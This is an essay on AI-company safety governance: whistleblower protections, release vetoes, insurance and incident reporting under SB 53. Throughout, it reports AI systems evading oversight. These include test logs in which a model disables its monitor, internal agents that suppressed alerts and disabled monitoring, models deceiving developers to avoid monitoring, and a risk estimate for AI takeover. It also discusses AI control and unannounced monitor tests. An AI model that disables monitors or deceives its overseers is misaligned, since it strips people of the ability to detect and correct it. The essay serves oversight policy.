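US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which gave them a better chance of a vote. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that Grassley's bill is the strongest proposal because it would protect people who report a danger that breaks no law, and many of the most serious AI risks are not yet illegal.

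SB 53 protects employees who report a catastrophic risk, which must threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It also protects an employee who reports that a large developer has broken its own safety framework, however small the danger. This could be useful where a framework clearly requires a test and the company skipped it, but not where the framework says only that the company "may consider" a test, because skipping it would not break the framework.

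Retaliation is also hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a safety executive who had objected to a product launch a few weeks earlier. The company gave an unrelated reason, which the executive disputes. Under SB 53, once an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. But the employee must first show that connection, and a manager who disliked being challenged may sincerely believe there wasn't one.

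### Why a convenient judgment is hard to report

These laws offer little protection to the tester who worried about the six ambiguous logs, because the company broke no rule by going ahead. Under SB 53, the tester would need reasonable cause to believe that the release created a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, which the logs probably don't provide. Grassley's bill would cover smaller harms, but the danger would still have to be specific and substantial.

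Lawmakers could instead protect anyone who tells a regulator, in good faith, that a company's published account of a test differs from what its staff saw. The tester could then report the six logs and the system card's description of them without having to prove that the model was dangerous. Regulators would receive more reports that led to no action, though the False Claims Act research gives some reason to think the number would be manageable.

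Even a very broad whistleblowing law depends on someone believing that something is wrong, so nobody will report a bad decision if self-serving bias has persuaded everyone at the meeting that it is fine.

A public warning can have an effect even when nobody has broken a rule. Jacob Coxon reported no breach at Anthropic, but his resignation was the main motivation for a bipartisan Senate bill on AI safety, according to reports relayed in LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

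### Objections that managers must answer

Companies can also make it easier to object before a launch, when nobody yet needs a court's protection. Barkett and colleagues recommend that staff record safety objections formally, that managers reply in writing, and that the objections also go to someone outside the chain of managers under pressure to launch. The product lead would then have to explain in writing why six runs out of 200 didn't matter, and someone with less at stake would read both the objection and the reply.

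The evidence for this comes mainly from disasters. The officials who approved the Challenger launch never heard that the booster manufacturer had first advised against it. An objection sent to them automatically would have told them, though they might have launched anyway. In the disasters that Barkett and colleagues studied, people raised concerns through the proper channels and managers followed proper process in overruling them, so making sure that decision-makers hear an objection is not enough. Research on accountability suggests that the product lead's reply to an objection should go to someone whose opinion the lead can't guess, because people think more critically when they don't know their audience's views.

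Busy, well-meaning people could easily turn the objection process into a formality. If a launch attracts 40 objections, managers will start using a standard reply, such as "addressed by monitoring". Testers may stop filing objections they are unsure about because each one gives a colleague an evening's work. A friendly manager may settle a concern over coffee before anyone writes it down. The company could detect some of this by counting how many objections changed a decision and checking whether that number falls as launch dates approach.

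### Safety staff outside the product line

A tester whose boss is responsible for the launch knows which answer the boss wants. Companies can reduce this pressure by putting safety staff under a manager whose budget and promotion don't depend on the product. According to Barkett and colleagues, NASA's safety engineers before the Challenger disaster reported to the same managers who were under pressure to launch.

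Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) found that American banks whose risk managers were more powerful and independent before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it and a lower risk of extreme losses. This may be because cautious banks were more willing to give risk managers power, although the researchers tried to control for this.

A safety team can lose its independence even if it remains formally separate. The board that investigated the 2003 loss of the shuttle Columbia found that NASA's safety staff depended on the shuttle program for funding, so the program's costs and schedule could influence them without anyone intending it. At an AI company, a separate safety team may need the product team's engineers to run its tests, and may see only the results those engineers think are worth sending. Executives may later merge the two teams to help them work together, which may improve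 the tests but ends their separation. Separate management also doesn't remove the financial incentive created by equity, since both teams hold shares in the same company.

### Who can veto a release

A veto is stronger than an objection because it blocks the launch until the person holding it agrees. Barkett and colleagues want safety organizations to be able to delay or halt a deployment without being overruled by managers under pressure to launch.

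Several vetoes help more when the people who hold them judge independently. Suppose three people must approve every release, and each would approve a dangerous one 70% of the time. If they judge independently, all three will approve about 34% of dangerous releases. If they read the same summary, own the same shares and talk beforehand, the figure could be close to 70%. Vetoes also block some safe releases. If each person blocks 10% of safe models, three people judging independently will block about 27% of them.

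There is little direct evidence on vetoes in AI companies. OpenAI stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after safety concerns, but its leaders supported that decision, so the case doesn't show that anyone could have stopped the launch against their wishes. At Arthur Andersen, the internal standards group could only advise on Enron, and the firm's leaders overruled it.

At OpenAI, a board committee can halt a release as well as review the leadership's decisions. The company agreed to give the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, this veto in an agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware when it restructured in October 2025. It is the clearest veto at the three companies. But the foundation has a financial interest in OpenAI. It held about 26% of the company after the restructuring, so its charitable work also benefits when the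 company becomes more valuable.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer share the final decision. If both must agree, each has a veto. But Jared Kaplan, who became Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024, is a founder with a very large stake, like the chief executive. Only certain risk reports need approval from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have much less to gain.

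Google DeepMind no longer names the bodies responsible for these decisions, so outsiders can't tell who could stop a launch or what they would gain from it.

A veto over releases can weaken without being abolished. Someone who blocks one launch will hear about the lost customers, and may save the next refusal for a more serious problem. Product teams may ask for approval the day before a launch, when a refusal would be most disruptive. They can also call the launch "experimental", as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and postpone the full review. When the person who holds the veto leaves, a chief executive will naturally look for a "pragmatic" replacement who is less likely to block launches.

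A company can counter some of this self-interest by making a stop the default, as OpenAI now does with its 30-minute limit for explaining serious alerts. Someone who pauses a test under that rule doesn't have to prove that the test is dangerous or take personal responsibility for the delay.

### Imagining the failure before launch

In a pre-mortem, the people planning a launch imagine that it has already gone badly wrong and write down how it happened. Because the exercise assumes failure, pointing out a flaw is helpful instead of disloyal. Barkett and colleagues recommend doing a pre-mortem before deployment because it makes people say openly which risks they are accepting.

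Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked people to evaluate a plan for handling a flu epidemic. Those who did a pre-mortem lost more confidence in the plan than those who criticized it in the usual way or listed its pros and cons. Lower confidence would usually help a team that has underestimated a risk, though it isn't necessarily more accurate. A pre-mortem also resembles listing the weaknesses of one's own side, which greatly reduced bias among Babcock and colleagues' students but worked less well in later studies.

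A team that wants to launch can do a pre-mortem sincerely and learn nothing from it. People may imagine failures they have already prevented, or minor ones such as an overloaded server. If they hold the session after announcing the launch date, they will probably look for problems that a small fix can solve. The exercise would be more useful if they did it before the safety tests and wrote down which test result would make each imagined disaster believable. If someone had written "the model disables its monitor", the six logs would have been harder to explain away.

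### Liability and compulsory insurance

The threat of a lawsuit can deter a company that sees a risk and could afford to pay for the harm, but it does little to correct a company's sincere underestimate of the risk.

Members of Congress proposed several stricter rules in autumn 2026. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. Their draft would also override state AI laws, possibly including parts of SB 53.

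Under a duty of care, a court typically compares what the company did with what a reasonable company would have done, so a sincere belief that the precautions were adequate is no excuse. But managers who hold that belief also think they are meeting the duty, so the threat of liability may not change their behavior directly. It could still help if the company's lawyers respond with a list of precautions that staff must take however safe they think the model is. A government power to block models would go further by letting officials make the final judgment of a model's safety, although they would depend heavily on the developer's evidence.

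Compulsory insurance can also correct for a developer's sincere underestimate of risk, because it adds a second estimate from an insurer, who loses money if that estimate is too low. Suppose a model could cause $1 billion in damage. The product lead puts the chance at one in 200, an expected loss of $5 million, while an insurer puts it at one in 20 and charges at least $50 million. Even if the product lead still believes the lower estimate, the company must pay the premium, take precautions that lower it, or drop the launch.

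*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that insurance reduces harm only if insurers' efforts to make companies safer outweigh moral hazard, the tendency of companies to take less care when someone else pays for their accidents. Insurers can charge riskier customers more, inspect them, make them pay part of each loss and refuse to cover those who ignore safety standards. Trout expects the largest gains for catastrophes that harm people other than a company's customers, because market pressure does little to prevent them and overconfidence about them is strongest.

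Trout therefore recommends a requirement that covers only catastrophic risks and stops developers from insuring themselves through their own subsidiaries. The ideal insurer would be a specialized mutual, owned by the developers it covers. Each developer would help pay for its rivals' accidents, so it would have good reason to inspect those rivals. People also see bias more readily in others than in themselves. But all the owners would like to believe that AI is safe and premiums should be low.

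Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and would benefit from such a requirement, though the company did not fund the research. Critics of this kind of regulation point to insurers that charged too little to win customers, or that encouraged customers to comply superficially and hide information. Nobody has a record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium. An insurer also can't lose more than its assets, so insurance has the same limit as liability for the worst catastrophes.

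### Incident reports and false safety statements

Incident reporting can correct sincere misjudgments by giving a company facts it lacks. A developer that treats a disabled monitor as a one-off error might reconsider if it learned that three rivals had seen the same thing.

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. But the definition leaves out many warning signs. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a "materially increased catastrophic risk".

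The company makes that judgment first, and can make it in the way that suits it. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) describes OpenAI's disclosure in October 2026 that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. An employee who thought the agents had only found a shortcut could sincerely conclude that this was not a critical safety incident. The law would work better on such employees if it required a report whenever a model disabled its monitor, regardless of how anyone interpreted the behavior.

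Voluntary disclosure gives the company even more discretion. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents of lost control to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27. Aviation encourages fuller reporting by separating it from punishment. American pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty. For serious accidents, Barkett and colleagues recommend copying the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates independently of both the aviation regulator and the industry and publishes its findings in full.

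SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements that were both made in good faith and "reasonable under the circumstances". An executive who makes a false reassuring statement therefore breaks the law if they know it is false, or if they sincerely believe it on very weak evidence. An executive who leans toward the convenient reading of six ambiguous logs probably does not, because a reasonable person could read them the same way. The exemption is fair, since nobody could write honestly about uncertain risks if every mistake were illegal, but it also protects many of the mistakes an ordinary developer makes.

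The fines are too small to deter a company that weighs them against a valuable launch. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, or about 2% of one average Anthropic employee's equity. California sued OpenAI under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Xinhua reports that the state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation of the unfair competition law. If the court counted one violation per defendant for each of 80 incidents, the total would be $400,000. The court could count violations differently, and the state also wants a court order and any profits from the alleged violations, which could cost OpenAI far more.

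### Measures chosen for show

Outside pressure can make a company do more for safety, but not necessarily the most useful things. Redwood Research argued in August 2026 that a company under pressure from regulators, the public or poorly informed staff will choose whatever satisfies them at the lowest cost. Outside risk assessors have a similar problem, because they must concentrate on points they can justify to their audience. Lawmakers have to choose safety measures in advance, and companies can lobby to change them.

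Buck Shlegeris, who wrote the essay, also doubts that a legal limit on risk would solve this. He expects AI companies to create perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of AI takeover each year, which no government would knowingly permit. So if a law set a limit, he would expect the error to be in the company's risk assessment rather than in a limit set too high. Self-serving bias makes that error more likely, since a company that must show its risk is below 1% has a strong reason to conclude that it is.

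Shlegeris's objection is persuasive when the people applying pressure can't tell useful measures from ones that only look impressive. Employees know which measures would help and can see whether the company carries them out. He therefore thinks negotiation by valued staff can produce more efficient choices than outside pressure, if those staff are willing to press for them.

A safety measure that outsiders can check can reduce risk more than a stronger one they can't, because a company may not fully carry out work that nobody checks. Suppose a company could remove 30% of a risk through careful work, done properly, that nobody outside can observe, or 10% through a simple safeguard that an inspector can test. If deadlines and optimism lead the company to do only a fifth of the careful work, it removes just 6% of the risk, less than the simple safeguard would.

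Redwood Research accepts part of this reply. Shlegeris favors methods that work even when a company isn't sincerely trying to make them succeed, which is partly why he has promoted AI control. AI control means limiting the harm a model could do even if it were trying to cause harm. Outsiders can evaluate it more reliably than they can evaluate a model's intentions.

Regulators can also ask for results instead of safeguards. If a rule only said that every company must monitor its models, a company could comply with a monitor that nobody watches. An inspector could instead arrange for a test program to switch off the monitor at 20 unannounced times, and count how often the staff noticed and stopped the work.
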